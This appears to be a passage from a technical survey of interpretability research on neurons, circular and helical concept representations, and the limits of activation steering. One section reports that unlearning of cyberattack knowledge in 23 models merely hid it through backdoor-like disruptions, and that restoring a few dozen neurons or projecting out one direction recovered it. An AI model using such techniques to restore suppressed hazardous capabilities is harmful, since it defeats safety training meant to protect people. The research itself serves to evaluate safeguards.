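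The improvement in mathematics is less impressive than it looks, because the edit removed an obstacle and taught the model no new mathematics. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) points out that Qwen3.5-0.8B comes with its long "thinking" mode switched off by default, and that with that mode on, the unedited model already scores 44 to 52% under the same token limit. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

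Astra used code to find the edit, whereas in some of Takehi and colleagues' experiments on tiny networks it had simply looked at the weights. honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, notes that it wrote Python programs and could run the model on 50 batches of problems, much as a human engineer would. The best attempt took 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, including a 4.7-hour service outage, according to Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*.

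### Neurons as gated steering vectors

Astra's edit works through the neurons because each neuron already adds a fixed vector, scaled by an amount that depends on the input. Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic call a neuron a context-gated steering vector. Researchers had largely given up on interpreting single neurons because many respond to unrelated texts. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron writes as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to a question about a password-cracking tool and to one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it promotes "John", as in John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

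Other work from the same month also supports using neurons as units. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero at each step, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. But although each neuron may be easy to describe, a large model's output still depends on the sum of a very large number of them. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss in 23 models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total. In Gemma 3, the number per token grew from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest.

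In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons that they or a Claude agent had selected. These detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as vectors from trained methods.

Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to study unlearning, which means training a model to forget something, in this case knowledge useful for cyberattacks. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes their results for 23 models trained this way. On a multiple-choice test of 1,987 questions, some of the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. They then removed the letters A to D and compared the probabilities each model gave the full text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models,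 the right answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

The training methods hid the answers in two ways. In some models, text about cybersecurity set off a disturbance that disrupted the rest of the computation, much like a backdoor. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test worked this way. In models trained with four other methods, including gradient ascent, the answer seemed to form in the middle layers and then disappear near the output. There, training had made neurons that are active on all text 3 to 50 times as active as before, and in one method hundreds of times as active.

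Two interventions recovered answers that unlearning had suppressed. In several models, returning a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning put some of these answers back in first place. In models trained with K-FADE and CUT, unlearning had shifted the activations on cybersecurity questions in a common direction. Projecting out this direction raised the share of questions with the right answer in first place from 32–47% to 72–84%.

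Restoring a large set of weights could plausibly put the knowledge back, but a single direction can hardly contain the answers to hundreds of questions, because it has only a few thousand entries and is the same for every question. Deeb and Roger reached a similar conclusion in 2024 by fine-tuning unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten. Accuracy on other facts, which could not be inferred from the first set, recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning.

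## Concepts represented as curves and surfaces

Most of the edits described so far add or remove a fixed direction, which suits a concept with two values, such as positive and negative sentiment, or one that runs from less to more. The days of the week repeat in a cycle, so a straight line from Monday to Sunday would put two neighboring days at opposite ends. A circle keeps them next to each other and needs only two of the residual stream's thousands of dimensions. Language models seem to arrange some concepts in circles and others along helices, more complicated curves or curved sheets. Researchers often call such a shape a manifold.

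### The weekday circle

Suppose that the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. If k is 0 for Monday, 1 for Tuesday and so on, day k is at

(cos(360°k/7), sin(360°k/7))

This puts Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43) and Friday at (−0.90, −0.43).

The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78), and the step from Thursday to Friday is (0, −0.87). They have the same length but point in nearly opposite directions, 154 degrees apart. Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday step to Thursday gives (−1.28, 1.22), which is outside the circle and about twice as far from Friday as Thursday is.

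The seven steps from one day to the next form a closed loop, so they sum to zero. Averaging them to get a steering vector for "one day later" would therefore give the zero vector, but a matrix that rotates the plane by 51.4 degrees moves every day to the next.

Straight paths between days are also a problem because they leave the circle. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), only 0.22 of the radius from the centre, and the model represents no day there. The path around the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

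A linear probe can still detect any single day. Reading along Thursday's vector gives 1 for Thursday, 0.62 for Wednesday and Friday, and negative numbers for the other four, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Thursday.

The circles found in real models are less regular than ideal ones. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports that neighbouring days of the week are 44 to 60 degrees apart in Llama 3.1 8B.

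### Circles and helices in arithmetic

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* found evidence for weekday and month circles using sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The researchers grouped autoencoder features with similar output vectors and plotted the activations that each group reconstructed. They looked for features that cannot be split into independent parts (as a location can be split into latitude and longitude) or into parts that never occur together (such as breeds of dog).

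To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. They then moved the activation at the day's token to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they tried other points in the plane, the answer depended mainly on the angle. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

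Numbers combine circles with a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described the activation for a number a as

h_a = C·B(a)

where B(a) lists a itself and the values cos(360°a/T) and sin(360°a/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The fitted matrix C maps these nine numbers into the residual stream. With a single T, the formula traces an ordinary helix.

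The circle with T = 10 encodes the last digit. To add 27 and 35, start with their angles on this circle, 252 and 180 degrees. These add up to 432 degrees, which is the same as 72, the angle for 2, and 2 is the last digit of 62. Adding angles is not the same as adding vectors, because

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

contains products, so a nonlinear part of the model has to compute it. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark traced this step mainly to MLP blocks 14 to 18.

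Patching in the fitted helix point h_a instead of a saved activation raised the right answer's score by 7.21. The full activation raised it by 8.34, and the activation's first nine principal components raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to numbers in a random order had no such effect. But the helix did worse than the principal components on division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so it probably leaves out some structure that the model uses for these tasks.

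A model that represents a concept as a circle does not necessarily use that circle to calculate. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 into February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation at layer 18 from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying from month questions into addition prompts produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases.

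The patching experiment with weekdays therefore shows that later layers use the position on the circle to identify the day in the question, but it does not show that they rotate it to reach the answer. Mistral 7B may work differently from Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, the intermediate sum still lies on circles, but with periods of 2, 5 and 10 instead of 7 or 12.

### A curve for counting characters

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters it has read since the last break. The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 formed a winding curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so an accurate linear probe is not evidence that the model stores a quantity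 along a line.

A curve can represent 150 counts with vectors of similar length and still separate neighbouring counts. If the counts were evenly spaced on a line through zero, their vectors would have very different lengths, and normalisation would squeeze the longer ones together.

Storing the count on a curve also helps the model compare it with the line width. Attention scores are inner products. If two quantities x and y are stored along a line, their inner product is proportional to xy, which grows as either one grows. If they are stored as unit vectors on a circle, their inner product is the cosine of the angle between them, which is largest when they match. Rotating one vector first moves this peak to a chosen difference between the two quantities. Some of Claude's attention heads do something similar, so that they attend to the previous line break when the current line is nearly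 full. Several such heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the space left.

Removing the six dimensions greatly increased the model's prediction error only where the next token was a line break. In one prompt, Gurnee and colleagues took the part of the activation that represented a count of 42 characters and substituted the average for other counts. This changed whether the model started a new line.

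The last step is close to linear. Near the end of the model, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not. On real text, this boundary predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

### Steering along the curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared movement along a curve with movement along a straight line. For weekdays, their procedure in May 2026 was:

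1. Ask Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and save the activations at layer 28 of 32.
2. Average the activations for questions with the same answer, which gives one point per day.
3. Fit a smooth curve through the seven points in calendar order.
4. Average the model's output probabilities for each day in the same way, and fit a curve through those too.
5. Choose a start and an end day. Replace the activation with each of 50 points along the activation curve between them, and record the outputs.
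6. Repeat step 5 along the straight line between the same two points.
7. Measure how far the outputs from each path are from the curve of normal outputs.

The distance between two sets of probabilities p and q is −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when p and q are identical. The table gives the cumulative distance along each kind of path, averaged over pairs of start and end values.

| Concept | Along the curve | Along the straight line |
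|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Probability moved smoothly from each day to the next along the curve, but jumped between non-neighbouring days along the straight line. Near the midpoint of the straight line, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any day. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would produce a smooth sequence of normal outputs. The path they found followed the activation curve more closely than a straight line did.

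The method extends to surfaces. In another experiment, the prompt was a random walk over a five-by-five grid of arbitrary words, and the average activations for the 25 words formed a curved sheet. Steering along one coordinate of the sheet moved the model's predictions mainly up or down the grid, and steering along the other moved them mainly left or right.

The straight path and the curved path start and end at the same activations, so the curve doesn't help someone who only wants to turn Monday into Thursday. It helps with the values in between. Using the curve requires knowing a concept's values and their order in advance. This is easy for weekdays but not for refusal or sycophancy, and Wurgaft and colleagues did not test those two concepts.

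It is doubtful that the points between days on a weekday curve mean anything. When Gupta and colleagues steered the same model along a weekday curve at layer 2 instead of layer 28, the outputs changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly between days. They suggest that steering at layer 28 looks smooth because so little computation follows it.

Gupta and colleagues found little evidence that the gaps represent the time of day. Phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" move the activation slightly towards Monday, but clock times moved it by at most 6.3 degrees, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" had effects of similar size. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along a direction for early and late, outside the circle's plane, changed it by one to two hours.

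As a prompt became less definite, the activation moved along one day's radius towards the centre of the circle, not around the circle towards another day, so the gaps between days did not represent uncertainty between them either. Much of the curve's advantage for weekdays may therefore come from passing through the days in between. Concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, might behave differently.

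### Linear concepts as tangent planes

*How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a way to separate linear features from curved ones without identifying either in advance. The method uses the tangent plane at an activation h, which contains the directions in which h can change slightly and still be an activation that the model produces.

If the model stores a concept as ac, where c is a direction and a is the concept's strength, then changing a moves h along c, so ac lies in the tangent plane. A point p on a circle around zero can only move at right angles to p, so p has no component in the tangent plane.

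For example, let h = (a, cos θ, sin θ), where the first entry is a linear feature and the other two trace a circle. At a = 3 and θ = 0, h is (3, 1, 0). Changing a moves h along (1, 0, 0), and changing θ slightly moves it along (0, 0, 1). Projecting h onto the plane of these two directions gives (3, 0, 0), the linear feature, and leaves a remainder of (0, 1, 0), the point on the circle.

Mackey and colleagues tried this on a small network trained to add on a 53-hour clock and to reconstruct a short list of numbers. When they kept only the tangent part of its activations, the network still reconstructed the list but added no better than chance. It could still add when they kept only the remainder, but it was much worse at reconstructing the list.

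Both parts were also read with the Jacobian lens in three language models. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the tangent part gave better readings than the whole activation on five of six test sets and equally good ones on poetry. The other two models gave different results on arithmetic. In OLMo 2 7B, the remainder gave better readings than the whole activation, while in Llama 3.2 3B, each part alone gave worse readings than the whole. These results suggest that most of what the lens reads is linear and that arithmetic relies more on curved features.

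However, the split works only if the vectors for points on the circle have a fixed length. If a weekday's vector grows and shrinks with the model's confidence, as Gupta and colleagues found, it can change along its own direction. It then lies in the tangent plane, as a linear concept's vector does, and the method would classify the circle as linear. Mackey and colleagues call their method a heuristic and do not guarantee that it catches every curved feature.

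### What remains linear

Models arguably still build these shapes from directions and read them along directions. Two directions span the plane of the weekday circle, and the researchers who found the circle agree that it is linear in this sense. Gurnee and colleagues closely reconstructed Claude's curve for 150 character counts from ten sparse autoencoder features.

A model can also use a single direction from a curved representation. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers, y₁ and y₂. Its activations for numbers lie on a curve, but patching along one direction per number was enough to change which number it chose. An attention head copies the first number to the position of the second, where the relevant part of the stream becomes

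v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂)

Here v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular directions, and f₁ and f₂ convert each number into an amount. MLP neurons then compare the two amounts. Hindupur and colleagues limit their claim to concepts that have an order and do not repeat, which excludes weekdays. They show only that these directions are sufficient to change the answer, so the model may have other ways to reach it.

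The reply that a curve still lies in a flat subspace is convincing about reading, but it doesn't help much in predicting which edits will work. An experimenter who knows the plane of the weekday circle may still not know that its centre represents no day or that "one day later" is a rotation. Any seven points also fit in a six-dimensional flat space, so the claim is informative only when the number of dimensions is small compared with the number of values, as with Claude's six dimensions for 150 counts.

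The reply fails for "onion" codes, which Csordás and colleagues found in 2024 in small recurrent networks that had learned to repeat a sequence. Lee and colleagues list them as a counterexample to the strong version of the hypothesis. In an onion code, a token's position determines the size of its vector, not its direction. Suppose each token has its own perpendicular unit vector, which the network multiplies by 1 if the token is in first place, 0.1 if it is in second and 0.01 if it is in third. Reading along the vector for "b" gives 0.1 if "b" is only in second place, 1 if it is only in first place and 1.1 if it is in both. No single threshold can detect whether "b" is in second place, because it would have to accept 0.1 and 1.1 but reject 1. A decoder has to identify the largest term and subtract it before it can read the next one.

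It is unclear how much this matters for large language models. Csordás and colleagues found that larger recurrent networks did use directions. A transformer also has less need for an onion code, because it can attend to earlier positions instead of packing a whole sequence into one vector. Lee and colleagues' point that each new model needs its own test also applies to counterexamples.

The table shows what each finding means for the versions of the hypothesis.

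| Finding | What it refutes | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday and month circles | Strong version, if every feature must be one-dimensional; subspace and intervention versions for "one day later" | Weak and measurement versions; composition as addition; intensity as scaling |
| Number helix | Strong version, in the same sense | Weak version, since the helix includes a line |
| Character-count curve | Strong version, in the same sense | Measurement version, since a linear probe reads the count |
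| Onion codes | Strong version; measurement and intensity as scaling in those networks | Weak version |
| Manifold steering | The assumption that straight lines pass through intermediate values | Intervention version for changing one given value into another |
| Number comparison in Qwen | No version | All versions |
| Tangent planes | No version | All versions |

Whether weekdays contradict the strong version depends on how one counts features. If the model represents only the seven days and nothing between them, one could call each day a one-dimensional feature with its own direction, and the strong version would still hold. But a list of seven features would not show that their directions follow the order of the week.

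## When scaling or combining vectors stops working as expected

The weekday circle shows that a model may not store a concept along a line. Even if a model does store sentiment along a line, doubling the strength of a sentiment vector may not double its effect, because the layers that read the activation are nonlinear. Users of steering vectors usually assume that more strength gives more of the same effect, and that adding two vectors gives both effects. Both assumptions can hold over a limited range, and both can fail completely.

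### Normalisation and fluency

Suppose the activation has length 10 and the steering vector is perpendicular to it. Each block receives a copy of their sum, rescaled to a standard length. The table gives each part's length as a share of the total.

| Length of the added vector | Share of the original activation | Share of the added vector |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89% | 45% |
| 10 | 71% | 71% |
| 30 | 32% | 95% |
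| 60 | 16% | 99% |

The squares of the added vector's share and the original activation's share add up to 100%, not the shares themselves. Increasing the added vector from 5 to 10 raises its share by 26 points. Increasing it from 30 to 60 raises its share by only 4 points but halves the share of the original activation, which carries information about the grammar, the topic and the preceding words. So at high strengths, increasing the vector further makes the model lose track of the text but pushes it very little further towards the concept.

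The same vector also has a different share at different tokens because activations vary in length. If the vector's length is 10, its share is 71% where the activation has length 10 but only 32% where the activation has length 30. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, found that activation lengths usually varied moderately in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models and much more in Gemma.

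### Thresholds and saturation

A steering vector may have no effect through a neuron until it is strong enough to push the neuron's input past a threshold. Attention can saturate as the vector gets stronger, because a head's weights sum to one. For a head that chooses between two positions, a score gap of 2 puts 88% of the weight on the favoured position, and a gap of 4 puts 98% there. Widening the gap to 8 adds less than 2 percentage points.

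Several neurons that read the same direction can even make an effect appear and then disappear. Let r be the reading along v, and let [x]₊ be x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Three neurons with thresholds 1, 2 and 3 can together write the amount

[r − 1]₊ − 2[r − 2]₊ + [r − 3]₊

along some output vector. This amount is 0 up to r = 1, rises to 1 at r = 2, and is 0 again from r = 3 onwards. Three more neurons with thresholds 5, 6 and 7 could write a different vector when r is around 6. A single direction would then have one effect at low strength and an unrelated one at high strength.

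Ordinary training shapes a layer's response only to activations that occur on the training text. If readings along v range from −4 to 4 on that text, training has not shaped the later layers to process a reading of 12 as three times as much of the concept as a reading of 4. They may process it as something else or produce nonsense.

### Angle and length

Adding a vector usually changes both the angle and the length of the activation. Aparin and Gaintseva separated the two effects for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on activations rescaled to length 1 were about as accurate as probes trained on the original activations, and probes trained only on the lengths did little better than chance. The models therefore represented these concepts almost entirely by angle.

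They then steered each token to a chosen cosine c with the steering direction. Let v be that direction as a unit vector, and let n be the unit vector along the part of the activation perpendicular to v. The steered activation points along

cv + √(1 − c²) n

One method rotates the activation to this angle and keeps its length. Another adds enough of v to reach the angle and lets the length change. For an activation of length 10 that is perpendicular to v, reaching c = 0.7 requires adding a vector of length 9.8 in the direction of v, which increases the activation's length to 14.

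At high values of c, rotation damaged fluency and general knowledge much more than addition did. To test the effect of length by itself, Aparin and Gaintseva rotated the activations and then multiplied them by a constant. At c = 0.7, multiplying by 1.2 reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 compared with plain rotation, while the measures of the concept changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

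The effect of multiplying the whole activation by 1.2 may come from the skip connection. Normalisation removes the factor before the next block reads the activation, so the block writes exactly the same vector as before. The skip connection adds that vector to a longer stream, so anything odd that the block writes in response to the unusual input counts for less. This is more likely than the suggestion that a longer activation leaves the model more room for information other than the concept, because scaling doesn't change the concept's share of the activation and the next block reads the same normalised input either way.

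Length mattered less when every token received the same added vector. In that case, restoring the original lengths afterwards made little difference. All the steering took place at one layer per model, three quarters of the way through, and used only difference-of-means directions.

### A range where strength is predictable

If later layers read a concept linearly, each unit of strength should add the same amount to the log-odds of the behaviour. With p as the probability of the behaviour and α as the strength,

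log [p/(1 − p)] = aα + b

where a measures the effect of the vector and b the model's initial tendency. The probability then follows an S-shaped curve. With a = 2 and b = −4, strengths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 give probabilities of 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Equal steps in strength thus have unequal effects on the probability, even though the response is perfectly linear in the log-odds. A curve that levels off near 100% is not by itself evidence against linearity.

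Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested this relationship with five personas, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say a given statement, and measured the probability of the answer, yes or no, that matched the persona. The prompt contained up to 128 earlier questions with matching answers. They steered with difference-of-means vectors and fitted the formula

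log [p/(1 − p)] = aα + b + cNᵏ

where N is the number of examples. The exponent k is below 1, so each further example adds less than the one before.

The formula's predictions for strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The results were similar for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Since the effects of examples and steering add up in the log-odds, one can replace the other. With the values of a and b above, c = 1 and k = 0.5, an unsteered model needs 16 examples to reach 50%, and a model steered at strength 1 needs 4. Near 50%, a small change in strength can switch a large share of the answers.

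The S-shaped curve held for strengths between −3 and 3 for psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilistic personas. Beyond a strength that differed between personas, the probability of a matching answer moved back towards 50%, even with many examples in the prompt. This could mean that the model answered at random or that it gave the same answer to every statement, since "yes" was the matching answer for half of them.

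The fit describes averages over many prompts, so it is consistent with steering failing or backfiring on many individual inputs. Bigelow and colleagues also found no clear effect of steering in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, and could not tell whether the model or their way of building the vectors was responsible.

### One vector with four effects

Hewitt's note of November 2026 describes vectors for which no such curve exists. In the first experiment, Hewitt trained a single vector v and four strengths, α₁ to α₄, so that each scaled vector αᵢv steers a language model towards a different task. At each strength, the model performed the intended task and not the other three. One task was to answer requests, such as describing a weekly visit to the corner shop, with text that another language model judges negative in sentiment. Hewitt chose negative sentiment because ordinary answers to such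 requests tend to be positive.

The training objective rewards the vector for making example responses more likely and adds a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Such penalties usually keep a steered model close to the original except where the task requires a change. If Lᵢ is the loss for task i, the experiment in effect looks for one direction on which all four of

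L₁(α₁v), L₂(α₂v), L₃(α₃v), L₄(α₄v)

are low. The direction has thousands of entries to adjust, and the six neurons in the earlier example show how later layers could respond differently at each strength. Hewitt's experiment doesn't establish whether they do it in this way.

In the second experiment, adding v₁ alone steered the model towards one task, and adding v₂ alone steered it towards another. Adding their sum steered it towards a third task unrelated to either.

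Hewitt presents the results as counterexamples to both parts of linearity as Olah describes it, that scaling a vector changes a feature's intensity and that adding vectors combines their features. Earlier counterexamples either were shapes that linear probes can still read, such as the weekday circle, or came from small recurrent networks. Hewitt's come from steering common language models toward ordinary goals.

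### Are trained vectors natural?

One objection is that these vectors may not correspond to anything the model represents on ordinary text, since gradient descent found them because Hewitt asked for strange behaviour. In that case, they would be little evidence of how the model represents features. The 800 nearly perpendicular "code" vectors make this plausible, since they worked only when they were much longer than the original.

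Hewitt sees no reason to regard differences of means or sparse autoencoder features as more natural than trained vectors, because an average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is itself an odd object and trained vectors steer better. Hewitt accepts that a formal definition of naturalness that excludes the counterexamples may exist, and invites anyone who relies on the distinction to provide one.

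The usual standards for judging whether a vector is natural conflict with one another. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla decomposed steering vectors for 950 concepts, built with four methods at five layers of Gemma 2 2B, into sparse autoencoder features. The feature that matched the concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, and no combination of method and layer did significantly better than chance. This may be because the autoencoders lack a good feature for many of these concepts. Successful steering can't establish which vector is natural either, because *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* found that many different vectors steer a model about equally well.

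An edit could count as natural if the edited activation stays within the range that ordinary text produces. An experimenter could check this for Hewitt's vector at each of its four strengths. But the test would also exclude much accepted steering, such as the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, which set a feature to ten times its highest normal value.

The objection is stronger if it defends only a claim about how models store features. Olah's two principles describe how a model represents features when it processes text, while Hewitt's experiments test how later layers respond to vectors that an experimenter adds. A model could store negative sentiment along one direction, with longer vectors for stronger sentiment, and still respond to Hewitt's v in four different ways. Even if this defence is right, someone who steers models can't assume that a vector tested at strength 4 will do more of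 the same at strength 8.

Hewitt acknowledges that the weak version of the hypothesis is still tenable, because some directions may behave linearly even if others don't. The personas studied by Bigelow and colleagues seem to be examples, within limits. Hewitt objects to treating linearity as a dependable fact in interpretability or safety work. The practical advice is to expect that a network may process any intervention in a complicated way, and to put effort into strong evaluations.

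### Adding several vectors at once

Even without trained counterexamples, vectors can interfere when an experimenter adds more than one, most simply because they overlap. If two unit vectors have a cosine of 0.3, adding both at strength 5 raises the reading along each by 5 + 0.3 × 5 = 6.5. With a cosine of −0.3, each reading rises by only 3.5. The experimenter can correct for this by solving for the strengths that produce the intended changes, as the Jacobian lens swap does with its pseudoinverse. With a cosine of 0.3, adding each vector at strength 3.85 raises each reading by the intended 5.

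Normalisation causes interference even between perpendicular vectors. Suppose again that the activation has length 10 and that each added vector also has length 10.

| Vectors added | Share of the original activation | Share of each vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 71% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 33% | 33% |

Each new vector weakens the others as well as the text. Increasing all the strengths to compensate would reduce the text's share still further.

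Thresholds are harder to correct for. Suppose a neuron switches on only when its reading is above 3, and each of two vectors raises that reading from 0 to 2. Neither vector alone has any effect through this neuron, but together they raise the reading to 4 and switch it on, and it may write something unrelated to both. Hewitt's second experiment is an extreme version of this, because the result was a third task, while overlap alone should produce a distorted mixture of the first two.

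Combining vectors has had mixed results. Kocielnik and colleagues usually managed to push a model's self-reports and its behaviour in opposite directions, while Todd and colleagues' sums of function vectors worked well for some tasks and badly for others. Hewitt cites two studies, by van der Weij and colleagues (2024) and Hong and colleagues (2026), that found it difficult to steer robustly towards several concepts at once. Both offer techniques that improve such steering, which suggests that part of the problem is how researchers combine vectors.

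### The cylindrical representation hypothesis

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) proposes an explanation for such irregular results in which concepts are still fixed directions but can overlap. For a given input, d is the change from the original activation to one that leads to a fluent answer expressing the concept. The hypothesis treats d as a sum of contributions from several concepts, each with a part along d and a part perpendicular to it. Since the contributions add up to d, their perpendicular parts must cancel.

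For example, d = (4, 0) could be the sum of (3, 1) from the target concept and (1, −1) from another concept. The steering vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) are at the same angle to d, but the first should work better because it points in the target concept's direction, while the second is closer to the other concept's.

The direction of d is the axis of a cylinder around this input. A plane perpendicular to the axis captures the main directions in which the concepts deviate from it. When a steering vector deviates from the axis, the sector of the plane it deviates into determines whether the concept appears sooner or is delayed or suppressed. The cylinder differs from input to input, which would explain why a vector can work on one prompt and fail on another.

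According to Gao and colleagues, it is possible to predict how far a steering vector deviates from the axis, but not whether it falls in a helpful sector. When there are more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can give the same difference vector d. For example, if the concept directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), a difference of (2, 2) could be twice the third direction, or twice the first plus twice the second with none of the third.

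They tested these ideas on 100 concepts with Gemma 2B and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model:

- For individual inputs, they trained vectors of different lengths and used them to map how the loss varied around an axis. Some sectors favoured the concept and others opposed it, and the sectors stayed in roughly the same places as the strength increased.
- They gradually removed the part of each steering vector perpendicular to d. The more of it they kept, the lower the strength at which the concept appeared, but incoherent text also began at lower strengths.
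- They compared pairs of inputs with similar differences d. The similarity did not predict whether the concept would appear at similar strengths (a correlation of −0.034).
- They fitted a formula in which the effect of steering is proportional to sinᵐθ cosⁿθ, where θ is the angle between the steering vector and d. The correlation had a single clear peak as they varied the total exponent, as they had predicted.

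The maps are the most direct evidence for sectors. The second result has a simpler explanation, because removing part of a vector shortens it, and a shorter vector should act later and do less damage whatever its direction. The lack of correlation in the third test fits the hypothesis, but also fits any other account in which d leaves out something important, such as nonlinear responses in later layers. The formula in the fourth test gives zero when the steering vector points exactly along d, yet the hypothesis treats that direction as ideal.

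Gao and colleagues work in an idealised space where every point corresponds to a particular output, and approximate it with the model's activations. Their hypothesis therefore gives a different account of how concepts combine but doesn't address thresholds or saturation. Scaling up a steering vector doesn't change its direction, so the vector stays in the same sector. The hypothesis can explain why one vector affects two prompts differently, but not why Hewitt's vector switches between four tasks as its strength changes.
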